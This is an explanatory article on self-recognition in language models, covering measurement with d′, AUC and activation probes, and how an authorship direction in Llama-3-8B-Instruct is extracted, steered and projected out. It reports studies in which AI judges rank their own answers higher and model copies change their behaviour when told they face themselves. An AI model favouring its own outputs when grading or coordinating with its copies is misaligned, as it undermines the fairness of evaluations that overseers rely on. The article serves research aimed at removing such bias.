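# Steering and erasing authorship directions in language models

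## Self-recognition and directions inside a language model

Self-recognition is a language model's ability to tell text it generated from text that a human or another model wrote. Some models have it to a modest degree. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) showed Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct one text at a time and asked whether it had written the text. On three of four collections of texts, the model gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after a human's in 57% to 66% of comparisons, where guessing gives 50%. They also found a single direction in the model's internal activity that controls the answer. Pushing along this direction makes the model claim texts it never wrote, and removing it makes the model claim fewer texts, whoever wrote them. It is less clear whether removing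 the direction erases the model's ability to recognise its own text or only one way of using that ability.

The main reason to remove self-recognition is that developers use language models to grade text, and a judge that recognises its own work may favour it. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) trained three models to recognise their own outputs, then had each rank answers from many models. In the training condition closest to the ranking task, two of the three moved their own answers up, by 0.76 and 0.45 places on average, while the third mostly moved its own down. One model trained to claim a rival's outputs instead moved the rival's answers up by 1.14 places, so it favoured the answers it had been trained to claim. Labels alone can have a similar effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that marking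 a text as the judge's own or as another's changed the score the judge gave it. The size of the bias in ordinary judges is still disputed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for other models' wrong answers, and only about half of the earlier findings stayed statistically significant.

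A second worry is that copies of a model, meaning the same parameters running in many deployments at once, may treat each other's output differently from a stranger's. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models played a game in which each player decides how much to pay into a common pot. In more than half of the prompt combinations, they changed their payments when told that they were playing against themselves. This information was in the prompt, so the models did not have to infer it from anyone's writing.

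### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens in between. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers (Llama-3.1-70B has 80), and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. The residual stream is this running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. In symbols,

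$$\mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell+1)} = \mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}_t^{(\ell)},$$

where $\mathbf{r}_t^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at token position $t$ as it enters layer $\ell$. The last term comes from a feed-forward network that works on one position alone. The middle term comes from attention, the only part of a layer that moves information between positions: each attention head assigns weights to the current position and the earlier ones, gathers information from their residual streams in those proportions, and writes the sum into the current one. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. People who study these vectors also call them activations.

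*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) points out that attention heads can recover information many layers after an earlier position received it, because layers add to the residual stream rather than overwrite it. When a model reads a summary and then answers a question about who wrote it, the evidence is spread across the summary's tokens, while the answer forms at a later position. Editing only the later position to remove authorship information therefore leaves the evidence at the earlier positions unchanged.

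Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a large body of existing text, which produces a base model. They then post-train it on conversations, usually only on the assistant's side, using example replies or ratings of replies. This produces a chat model, often with "Instruct" in its name. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) argues that the two stages reward a model for learning different things. Pretraining doesn't reward a model for recognising its own outputs, because the model never encounters their consequences. Ackerman and Panickssery's results for Llama-3-8B fit this argument. The chat version scored above chance, while the base version scored between 48.5% and 50.3% on all four collections. They infer that the chat model learned during post-training what its own writing is like.

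### Directions, and what one can do with them

A vector of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is an arrow $\mathbf{v}$ of length one in that space. The component of an activation $\mathbf{h}$ along $\mathbf{v}$ measures how far $\mathbf{h}$ lies in that direction. It is written $\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{h}$ and computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. An authorship direction is one along which activations differ between text the model wrote, or claims to have written, and other text.

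Suppose that activations have only two dimensions, and that those for the model's own texts scatter around (2, 1) and those for everyone else's texts around (−2, −1). Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the vector (1, 0), so that an activation's component along $\mathbf{v}$ is its first coordinate.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Here, the probe could be a vertical line through the origin, with the model's own texts on the right and other texts on the left. Using a probe doesn't change how the model runs.

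Steering means adding a scaled copy of the direction while the model runs, with the model's parameters unchanged:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}.$$

With $\alpha = 4$, steering moves another author's text from (−2, −1) to (2, −1), the side where the model's own texts lie. It moves every other text by the same amount, so the gap between the two groups doesn't change. Steering can therefore raise the share of texts that a model labels as its own (its claim rate) without changing how well it separates its own texts from others (its sensitivity).

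Projecting out sets the component along the direction to zero:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}.$$

Projecting out the horizontal direction sends (2, 1) to (0, 1) and (−2, −1) to (0, −1). Every point lands on the vertical axis, so the old probe is useless. Steering can be undone by subtracting the vector that was added, but a projection can't be undone because it merges points that differed only horizontally. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gives a more general formula, $\mathbf{h} + (T - \mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{h})\mathbf{v}$, which sets the component to any value $T$. Projecting out is the case $T = 0$.

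In the picture, though, the two groups are still separate, one above the origin and one below, so a new probe that draws a horizontal line would separate them as well as the old one did. The stricter goal of erasure is to change the activations so that no linear classifier, even one trained after the edit, can predict authorship better than a constant guess. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does this with the smallest average squared change to the activations. The guarantee covers only classifiers with straight boundaries, and the layers after the edit can form curved ones.

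All of this assumes that a concept such as authorship corresponds to a direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of this assumption, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, that nearly all are. The strong version also includes the claim that different features' directions are at right angles, so changing one feature leaves the others alone. Steering can work under the weak version, but removing authorship without affecting other features depends partly on the strong one. If the authorship direction overlaps with the direction for politeness, for example, projecting out the first also removes part of the second. The paper notes that the directions are rarely at exact right angles in practice.

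A direction that a probe can read is also easily confused with one that the model uses, though sometimes they are the same. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), researchers trained a probe to read from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B how much of its answer was still to come. Adding the probe's direction while the model worked on 1,319 school mathematics problems changed the length of its answers, but the usable range was narrow. At two of the three layers tested, only one setting, a moderate push towards shorter answers, had the intended effect while keeping the text reasonably fluent.

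In other work, a direction that separates cases well does not always steer the model well. *How Language Models Choose Sides* studies conflicts between instructions and found that the direction that best separated the cases steered poorly, causing refusals and repetition when added. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports seven ways of choosing a direction meant to raise a model's success rate. None did so consistently, though the evaluations were small. The usual explanation is that a probe will pick up anything that correlates with the label. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote longer texts than the humans did in three of Ackerman and Panickssery's four collections, so an authorship probe trained on the untrimmed texts could score well from length alone.

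### Three meanings of "my text"

The label "this is my text" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the text resembles what the model would write, that an AI rather than a human wrote it, or that the model is producing it now. Researchers looking for one of these meanings may find a direction that encodes another.

Most tests of self-recognition measure whether a text resembles the model's own writing, since a chat model usually has no memory of the conversation in which it wrote something. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' knowledge about themselves, calls the task "amnesic authorship attribution" because the model has to rely on regularities in the text. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written various one-sentence news summaries, about 30 of each kind. The model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own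 summaries and about the same for the base model's, which it could have written but hadn't. It gave almost no probability to having written human summaries or famous passages. G. then had the model write summaries in character and asked the ordinary assistant whether it had written them. It gave a probability of 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's, although the same parameters had produced both. The answer about the pirate's summaries is wrong about their origin, but it is sensible as a judgement of resemblance.

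A model could pass many recognition tests using only the coarser distinction between AI and human text. When Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all texts to the same length, Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost most or all of its ability to tell its own writing from other chat models' writing, but it could still tell its own writing from human writing. They consider this compatible with true self-recognition, because post-training makes chat models sound alike. However, the result would be much the same if the model had learned only what chat models in general sound like.

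*Represented but misread* (2026) studies a direction of this coarser kind, which separates AI text from human text. In six of 17 settings, shifting a text along this direction changed the model's answer more than shifting it along control directions did. In all six, a shift towards "AI" made the model answer "human" more often. None of the six results would remain significant after correcting for 17 tests, but a second comparison supports them. In 23 of 25 settings, a shift from the average human text to the average AI text moved the answer in the same direction as the difference between the model's actual answers to the two kinds of text. The activations appear to contain the information needed to tell the two apart, but the model appears to use it in the wrong direction. If so, removing the direction would, if anything, improve the model's answers.

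The third meaning concerns whether a model produced the words in its current turn. Researchers can insert words at the start of that turn as if the model had written them, which is called a prefill. G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and prefilled its reply with "Haggis is". They then had the model report whether its answer had been prefilled. Across five such topics, it assigned a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 to a prefill. Style is very unlikely to have revealed the insertion, because the researchers had taken the words from the model's own answer to a different question. The model detected a mismatch between the inserted topic and the one it had been about to choose. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes models that check the text they have produced against a prior intention held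 in their activations.

Even this last kind of recognition involves more than one mechanism. A chat model predicts more confidently when continuing its own text than when continuing another model's, whether or not anyone asks it about authorship. G. and Lindsey traced part of that effect to an internal record of how unexpected each incoming token was. They found that the model's stated verdict on prefills does not depend on the same record.

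## Measuring recognition in a model's answers and in its activations

Researchers who want to remove self-recognition from a model first need to measure it, and they need more than one score. A model that stops claiming texts after an edit may have lost the ability to recognise its own writing, or it may just answer "No" more often. Even if its answers become random, its activations may still contain the information needed to tell its own texts from other people's. A useful baseline therefore records, on the same texts and before any edit, how often the model claims a text, how well its claims track true authorship, and how well a probe predicts authorship from its activations.

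### Showing the model one text or two

Most studies use one of two formats. In paired presentation, the model sees two texts on the same subject and picks the one it wrote. In individual presentation, it sees a single text and answers whether it wrote it. Paired presentation is easier, partly because it requires less knowledge. If one text is longer, the model can use length to tell them apart and only has to guess which length is typical of its own writing. With a single text, it needs some information about its own style to compare the text with.

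Another problem with asking a model to pick out its own text is that it may pick the text it thinks is best. Davidson and colleagues, in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), found no consistent self-recognition. According to the summary in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the models picked whichever answer they perceived as best. Whether such a model appears to recognise its own answer depends on whether it prefers that answer to the others.

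The order of the options matters in both formats, because models often favour an answer for its label or position. For instance, *Represented but misread* found that the base version of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, labelled 89% of short chat messages as AI text when the prompt named the two possible answers in one order, and none when the order was reversed. Ackerman and Panickssery dealt with this by showing each pair twice, with the model's own text once in each position, and scoring both passes, so that a model that always picks the first text scores exactly 50%.

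Choosing whose texts to compare with the model's own is harder. A model can tell its own texts from human ones just by recognising AI writing in general, but telling them from other chat models' texts may be so hard that it has no measurable ability to do so. Testing against both and reporting the results separately would show whether an edit has affected the model's recognition of AI writing in general or of its own writing in particular.

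### Claim rate, d′ and AUC

If a model wrote half of the texts in a test, a claim rate of 80% is too high, but the rate doesn't show whether the model can tell its own texts from the others.

Sensitivity does show this. The usual measure comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgement. The theory assumes that each text gives the judge some amount of evidence for "mine", that the amounts for the judge's own texts and for other texts form two bell curves of equal width, and that the judge answers "Yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Let $H$ be the share of its own texts that the model claims, and $F$ the share of other authors' texts that it claims. Then

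$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve: $z(0.31) \approx -0.5$, $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.69) \approx 0.5$ and $z(0.93) \approx 1.5$. A d′ of zero means that the model claims both kinds of text equally often. A negative d′ means that it claims other authors' texts more readily than its own.

Two imaginary models each judge 100 of their own texts and 100 by someone else. Model A attributes 69 of its own texts and 31 of the others to itself, so its d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. Model B attributes 93 of its own and 69 of the others to itself, so its d′ is 1.5 − 0.5, which is also 1. Model B has a lower threshold and attributes far more texts to itself, but it separates the two authors just as well. The last row of the table gives a real result from *Style, Not Self* (2026), which tested whether models recognise code they wrote. On one set of programming problems,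 xAI's Grok attributed 89% of its own programs and 72% of those by other models to itself.

| | Claims own texts | Claims others' texts | Claim rate | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 69% | 31% | 50% | 69% | 1.0 |
| Model B | 93% | 69% | 81% | 62% | 1.0 |
| Grok, on code | 89% | 72% | about 81% | 58% | about 0.6 |

Steering that only moved the threshold would turn model A into model B. Accuracy would fall from 69% to 62%, and someone who looked only at accuracy might wrongly conclude that the model had become worse at recognising itself.

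Yes-or-no answers are of little use if the model gives the same answer to nearly everything. With an open-weight model, researchers can read the probability of "Yes" instead and compute the AUC, the area under the curve that plots $H$ against $F$ as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen text of the model's own gets a higher probability of "Yes" than a randomly chosen text by someone else. Suppose that a model gives its own three texts probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, and three other texts 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. It never favours "Yes", so its claim rate is zero. But in seven of the nine possible pairings its own text has the higher number, which makes the AUC 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory the two measures are interchangeable:

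$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUC}).$$

Real models can show the same split. In a pilot for *Represented but misread*, Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether chat messages came from a human or an AI, and it labeled at most 14% of its own messages as AI. Its confidence ratings still ranked AI messages above human ones, with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90 depending on the prompt.

### What Llama-3-8B-Instruct can recognise

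The percentages that Ackerman and Panickssery report for individual presentation resemble the AUC, since they measure how often the model's own text scores higher than a human's. They therefore measure sensitivity, not the claim rate. The table gives the results for texts of equal length. The d′ values come from treating each result as an AUC and applying the formula above.

| Collection | Chat model | As d′ | Base model | Chat model without context | Pairs in which the model's own text had lower perplexity |
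|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN (news highlights) | 57.2% | 0.26 | 50.0% | 53.2% | 80% |
| XSUM (one-sentence news summaries) | 61.0% | 0.40 | 50.3% | 40.6% | 54% |
| DOLLY (summaries of Wikipedia text) | 52.3% | 0.08 | 49.5% | 52.2% | 64% |
| SAD (continuations of a passage) | 65.8% | 0.58 | 48.5% | 65.6% | 99% |

The DOLLY score doesn't differ significantly from 50%. The other three do, but the effects are small, so a reduction would be hard to detect. With 400 pairs of texts, for example, chance alone typically moves a score of 57% by about 2.5 percentage points. An experiment to show that an edit removed the ability on CNN-style texts would need thousands of pairs.

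The scores in the second column come from prompts that included the source article or opening passage and the writer's instructions. Without this context, the model did no better than chance on the news highlights and the Wikipedia summaries. It did worse than chance on the one-sentence summaries, giving "Yes" a higher probability after the human's sentence than after its own. Results on the continuations did not change, and on a further set of answers to Quora questions the model scored 62.3% without context. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to length, since the XSUM summaries have 20 to 30 words while the continuations and answers run to about 400 tokens. To recognise so short a summary, the model apparently has to work out which facts it would have picked from the article. A probe given only the summary would miss this evidence, because it depends on how the summary relates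 to the article.

Length also biased the model's answers more directly. Before Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed the texts, Llama's were typically about 1.5 times as long as the human ones on CNN and XSUM but only 0.7 times as long on DOLLY. The chat model tended to label longer texts as its own. This helped on the news summaries but hurt on DOLLY, where its score in paired presentation rose once all texts had the same length. On the news texts, the base model did the opposite and attributed the longer text to someone else, even though its own were longer.

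Ackerman and Panickssery take this contrast as a sign that the chat model's use of length may have reflected real knowledge of how it writes. That seems fair, since a person who knows that they write long letters knows something true about themselves. But length complicates attempts to erase authorship, because a probe can rely on length alone.

Perplexity is another shortcut that a model could use. It measures how badly a model predicts a text, and for a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is

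$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big).$$

A model usually predicts its own text better than a human's. This was true for 99% of pairs on SAD, so a model could have identified its own text almost perfectly by choosing the one it predicted better. Llama-3-8B-Instruct didn't choose this way. The correlation between relative perplexity and its choices in paired presentation never exceeded 0.16 in any comparison, and it was −0.04 on SAD against human texts. These results rule out a simple rule based on the perplexity of the whole text, but surprise at particular tokens could still matter. G. and Lindsey found that a record of surprise does affect how confidently a model continues a text.

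### Do models have the ability at all?

Researchers disagree about how far results like these generalise. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that several models, including the small Llama-2-7B chat model, could pick out their own summaries without extra training. Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Me, Myself, and AI*, used the harder task of recognising continuations and got mixed results, though some larger models were clearly above chance. Davidson and colleagues take the opposing view, as do Bai and colleagues, who tested ten models in *Know Thyself?* (2025). The literature review in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) calls the question contested and describes the result of *Know Thyself?* as a consistent failure, with models rarely above chance.

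Part of the disagreement comes from the test format. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng got their positive results largely by showing models pairs of texts. *Style, Not Self* points out that when Panickssery and colleagues showed one text at a time, every model except GPT-4 was near chance unless they had trained it for the task.

The mix of authors and the scoring method explain more. In *Know Thyself?*, each model judged 1,000 texts, 100 of its own and 900 by nine other models. A model that always answers "No" is right 90% of the time, and Bai and colleagues use this as their baseline for accuracy. A judge with a d′ of 1, nearly twice the best value in the table for Llama, would be right only 90.1% of the time, even with the best threshold for this mix. An accuracy below 90% is therefore compatible with a real, modest ability. It helps that the study also reports each model's F1 score, which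 doesn't count correct rejections of other models' texts, and how often each model answered "Yes".

Perhaps most importantly, the two sides often used different comparison authors. All the texts in *Know Thyself?* came from AI models, and at least one of its two collections kept them to about the same length. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also lost most of its advantage under these conditions. The positive result for Llama against human authors and the negative results against other models can therefore both be correct.

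The newest scores fit this reading. *Style, Not Self* reports results for five models on three sets of programming problems. Each model judged its own code and other models' code, one program at a time. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on own and other code, ranged from 49.4% to 58.2% over the 15 combinations. Only two of these, both from Grok, were significantly above chance after correction for multiple tests. The models differed much more in how often they claimed a program as their own. Grok and Google's Gemini answered "Yes" to between 58% and 97% of programs, Claude Haiku to at most 6%, and GPT-5 to none of 1,668. GPT-5 also declined to answer some questions, usually saying that it could not know whether it had generated the code.

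That explanation may well reflect how developers train their models to talk about themselves. GPT-5's sensitivity therefore can't be estimated from yes-or-no answers, since a model with perfect recognition and a habit of disclaiming would also have a claim rate of zero. An edit that gave an open-weight model this habit would bring its claim rate to zero too, and only the probabilities behind its answers could show whether anything else had changed.

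A model might be able to sort texts by author without knowing which author it is, and neither format can distinguish these two abilities. *AwarenessBench* tests them separately, using 600 questions in total. The model sees a pair of texts by "Entity 1" and "Entity 2", one of which is the model itself. In one task, it says which entity it is. In the other, it sees a new pair and matches each text to its entity, which requires only a comparison of styles. This distinction helps in planning an edit, because removing the link between a style and "me" should harm only the first task, while removing the model's ability to perceive style should harm both.

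### Reading authorship from activations

In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that models often have information about a text's authorship without expressing it, so poor answers don't prove that the information is missing. (*Represented but misread* cites the 2026 version, titled *From Implicit to Explicit*.) They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. The texts were answers to questions about medicine, law, finance and other subjects, written by humans, ChatGPT and the three models. Asked about one text at a time, the models were right in 39%, 49% and 49% of cases on average.

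Zhou and colleagues then took each model's final-layer activation at the last token. They computed the 64 directions that best capture these activations for a set of the model's own texts, and another 64 for the other author's texts. To classify a new text, they measured how much of its activation lay within each set of directions and assigned the text to the set with the larger share. Finally, they pushed the activation strongly towards the matching answer so that the model would output it. Average accuracy rose to 83% for Qwen, 66% for Llama and 88% for DeepSeek.

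These figures measure how well a classifier can read authorship from the activations. They don't show that the model could use the information by itself, because the final step gave it the answer. Accuracy also varied with the comparison author. For Qwen, it was 99.5% against human texts and 94% against ChatGPT's, but 74% against DeepSeek's and 66% against Llama's. Much of the signal probably comes from differences between human and AI writing, or between older and newer chat models, with a smaller part specific to Qwen.

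Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap to information lost when the model converts its last activation into probabilities for the next token. This explanation can't be complete, because the vocabulary has many more entries than the activation has numbers, so the full list of probabilities normally preserves nearly everything in the activation. The loss occurs when researchers look only at the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". It remains to be explained why the model doesn't use its evidence about authorship to set those two probabilities.

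A classifier on activations can also succeed where perplexity fails. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) compares the two methods on 8,192 news articles, using human summaries and summaries by the model under test. When the model also saw the original prompt, both methods were nearly perfect. Without the prompt, the classifier still worked, but perplexity didn't reliably beat chance for Llama models. The classifier did about equally well at almost every layer after the first. This helps detection but could complicate erasure, because an edit at one layer would have to deal with information that is already present in much earlier layers and may return in later ones.

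Probes also need controls, including one for the text's role in the conversation. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) tests the effect of role by presenting the same message as the assistant's, the user's or the system's. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the activations distinguished the assistant's message from the other two. If researchers take a model's own texts from its turns and human texts from the user's turns, they could therefore train an accurate "authorship" probe that detects only whose turn it is.

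### When the probe is right and the answer is wrong

The most detailed comparison of probes with answers concerns a related judgement, whether a human or an AI wrote a text. In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock studied six open-weight base models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions. The German texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Larger commercial models had written the AI texts, so none of the tested models was judging its own work. The results are therefore not direct evidence about self-recognition, but they show how far a model's answers can differ from what probes find in its activations.

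| German texts | Probe, median d′ | Base models' answers, range of d′ | Post-trained models' answers, range of d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

Probes separated the two kinds of text well in every model. The models' own answers were mostly near chance, and many were below it. A general bias towards answering "human" can't explain the below-chance results, because it would shift the answers to all texts equally. In these cases the models used the evidence in the wrong direction, as they did in Laubrock's steering tests.

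When Laubrock gave each post-trained model and its base model the same prompt, the post-trained model had lower sensitivity in 14 of 18 comparisons. The mean change in d′ was −0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.56 to −0.11. Results varied considerably with the wording of the prompt, so the decline holds on average but not for every model and type of text. It contrasts with the results for Llama, where only the post-trained version could recognise its own writing. Laubrock suggests that post-training might sharpen a model's recognition of its own output while distorting its judgement of AI text in general. This remains a conjecture because his models, languages and research question differed from those in the Llama work.

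He tested the probes only on texts from sources that they hadn't seen in training, so that they couldn't rely on the topic, and he confirmed that they fell to chance when he shuffled the labels. But a classifier that counted words and pairs of words, with no access to any language model, did as well or better, with a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages. The probes may therefore have been detecting little more than vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues used the models' unaided answers as their baseline, so we don't know whether a word-counting classifier could have matched their results too.

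Probe results also depend on the position from which researchers take the activations. Laubrock trained probes on a base model and tested them on its post-trained version. They worked almost as well on the tokens of the text, but at the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, their d′ fell by 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the upper third of the layers. For two models, he also copied activations from one version into the other. By the middle of the network, copying the activations at the text tokens had no effect on the answers, but copying those at the positions after the text carried over the change caused by post-training. A baseline for erasure should therefore include probes at both the text tokens and the last position of the prompt.

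Laubrock then tested whether training could make the model's answers reflect the authorship information in its activations. He fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 judgements of German news texts, labelled as human or AI. With correct labels, d′ rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, compared with −0.06 and 0.03 when he assigned the labels at random. He also trained new probes at the answer position on each fine-tuned model, and they detected about as much authorship information as in the original. An edit to a model could likewise reduce its answers to chance while leaving authorship information that a probe can still easily read.

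On the chat messages, the same correct labels made the answers worse than chance, with a d′ of −0.58. This happened because features typical of AI-written news were more common in the human chats. A probe that Laubrock had trained on news therefore scored the human chats as more AI-like than the AI-written ones, and classifiers that only counted words made the same error. After training, the model's answers to individual chat messages closely followed the news probe's scores. For these texts, at least, no single direction represents "AI" in both genres, so an authorship direction found in one collection needs testing on others before anyone removes it.

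## Extracting an authorship direction

To find an authorship direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Ackerman and Panickssery recorded the model's activations while it judged its own texts and human texts, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The result depends on which trials are averaged and where in the prompt the activations are recorded. The vector could reflect how the model perceives a text, the answer it is about to give, or a mixture of the two. This matters for erasure because removing the perception would have a different effect from removing the answer.

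### From 734 pairs to one vector

The extraction started with 734 pairs of texts from the four collections. Each pair had one text by the model and one by a human. The pairs were atypical because the model had judged both texts correctly and with high confidence in an earlier test with "Yes" and "No" as the answers.

Ackerman and Panickssery then asked the model about each text again, using a prompt that asked who had written it and offered two answers, labelled A and B. They used four similar pairs of answers, including "Someone else" and "Me", and "I wrote it" and "Another author wrote it". A always came before B, because the model sometimes got confused otherwise, but the answer attributing the text to the model appeared under each letter equally often.

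The model answered only about 68% of these prompts correctly, although it had been right about all of the texts before. It was right about both texts in 290 of the 734 pairs, and only those pairs went into the vector. If it saw each text once, these figures imply that it gave the same verdict on both texts in more than half of the pairs, and so got one of them wrong.

For these pairs, Ackerman and Panickssery recorded the residual stream at every layer for the last ten tokens. They describe these as the last ten tokens of each text, but they probably mean the last ten of the whole prompt, because the position they later used comes just before the model's answer. The prompt ends with an instruction to reply with A or B and the markers that open the assistant's turn, so its last ten tokens don't include any of the text being judged.

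At each layer and position, they averaged the differences between the model's own texts and the human ones, and scaled the result to length one:

$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{own}} - \mathbf{h}_i^{\text{human}}\big), \qquad \mathbf{v} = \frac{\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}.$$

Taking one vector per layer and position, across 32 layers and ten positions, gives 320 vectors. The researchers chose the one from layer 16 at the end of the prompt, partly because steering with it had the strongest effect.

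One more step deals with the wording of the answers. Placing the claiming answer under A and B equally often should keep the letters out of the vector, though selecting the correct trials afterwards could have upset the balance. Pronouns are harder to deal with, because the answer that claims authorship always contains a word such as "I" or "me". Ackerman and Panickssery therefore constructed a "nuisance" vector $\mathbf{n}$ from simple prompts that had nothing to do with authorship. These asked the model to output "A" or "B", "Yes" or "No", or words such as "My" or "Someone". The differences between the activations just before these outputs gave the nuisance vector, which they also scaled to length one. They then removed its component from the authorship vector:

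$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{n}^\top\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{n}.$$

This is the formula for projecting out, applied here to the vector itself and not to the model's activations.

A toy model with two coordinates shows how both steps work. The first coordinate tracks authorship, and the second rises when the model is about to use a first-person word.

| | Own text | Human text |
|---|---|---|
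| Pair 1 | (6, 3) | (2, 0) |
| Pair 2 | (4, 5) | (0, 2) |
| Mean | (5, 4) | (1, 1) |

The difference between the means is (4, 3), which has length 5, so $\mathbf{v}$ = (0.8, 0.6), which mixes authorship with pronouns. Suppose a prompt asking for the word "Me" produces the activation (2, 6) and one asking for "Someone" produces (2, 1). Their difference is (0, 5), so $\mathbf{n}$ = (0, 1). The component of $\mathbf{v}$ along $\mathbf{n}$ is 0.6, and subtracting $0.6\mathbf{n}$ from $\mathbf{v}$ leaves (0.8, 0), which points along authorship alone.

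The subtraction works less well when one nuisance vector has to cover several nuisances, as theirs apparently did. In a three-coordinate version of the example, the second coordinate tracks the letter, the third tracks pronouns, and $\mathbf{v}$ is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The average of the two nuisance directions, scaled to unit length, is about (0, 0.71, 0.71). Removing it from $\mathbf{v}$ leaves (0.8, 0.3, −0.3), which keeps half of the letter component and adds a pronoun component.

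Something like this may have happened in Llama. Ackerman and Panickssery report that their vector still favoured the letter A after the subtraction. When they added it while the model answered a question about Roman numerals, the model chose A even where A was wrong. This preference was weaker than the vector's effect on authorship, since adding the vector could still make the model choose "The author is myself" when that was answer B. The preference still makes some of their other examples less convincing. With the vector added, the model also claimed to be Optimus Prime, which they took as one sign that the vector represents "self" more broadly, but "I am" was answer A in that question.

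### What the choices build in

In all of the selected trials, the model claimed the texts it had written and denied writing the others, so the average difference can't separate true authorship from the model's verdict. A simplified example with two activation coordinates illustrates how much the selection matters. One coordinate represents style (+1 for the model's own, −1 for human), and the other represents the verdict (+1 for a claim, −1 for a denial).

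| Texts compared | Difference in style | Difference in verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Own and human, correct trials only | 2 | 2 |
| Own and human, all trials, 68% correct | 2 | 0.72 |
| Human only, claimed and denied | 0 | 2 |

Including the errors would have produced a vector that mostly reflects style, and comparing only human texts would have produced one that reflects only the verdict. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock used both kinds of direction for judgements of human and AI text, deriving one from all the texts, grouped by their true source, and the other from the variation in the model's own answers. The same comparison in Llama would help show what the authorship vector contains.

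Ackerman and Panickssery wanted a vector that controls the model's answers about authorship, so it made sense to select the correct trials. This selection is a drawback for erasure because, if the vector mainly represents the model's conclusion about authorship, removing it could change the answers without removing the information they are based on.

Sampling noise also means that two groups of activations almost never have exactly the same mean, so subtracting one mean from the other gives a vector even when the groups don't really differ. Laubrock therefore computed 50 differences between random halves of texts from the same class and compared their effects with that of his direction.

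Using human texts as the contrast causes a different problem, because features that Llama shares with other chat models can enter the vector. Ackerman and Panickssery report activations only for Llama's texts and human ones. They also had texts from several other models, and measuring how strongly these activate the vector would have been a useful check. If GPT-4's summaries activated it as strongly as Llama's, the vector would represent something closer to "AI-like" than "mine".

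The position where the vector is recorded also matters. At the last position, the model has read both the text and the question and is about to answer, so a vector recorded there is more likely to contain a decision, though it may also contain a summary of the evidence.

### Which tokens and texts match the vector

Ackerman and Panickssery decoded the vector with the Tuned Lens, which estimates which output tokens a vector from the middle of a network favours. The positive end favoured tokens such as "my", "I" and "match", and the negative end favoured "their", "different" and "other". These tokens are consistent with a vector that represents authorship, or at least the answer to a question about authorship. They also show that subtracting the nuisance vector didn't remove every link to pronouns. That may be unavoidable, since it would be strange for a concept of "self" to have no connection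 to the word "I".

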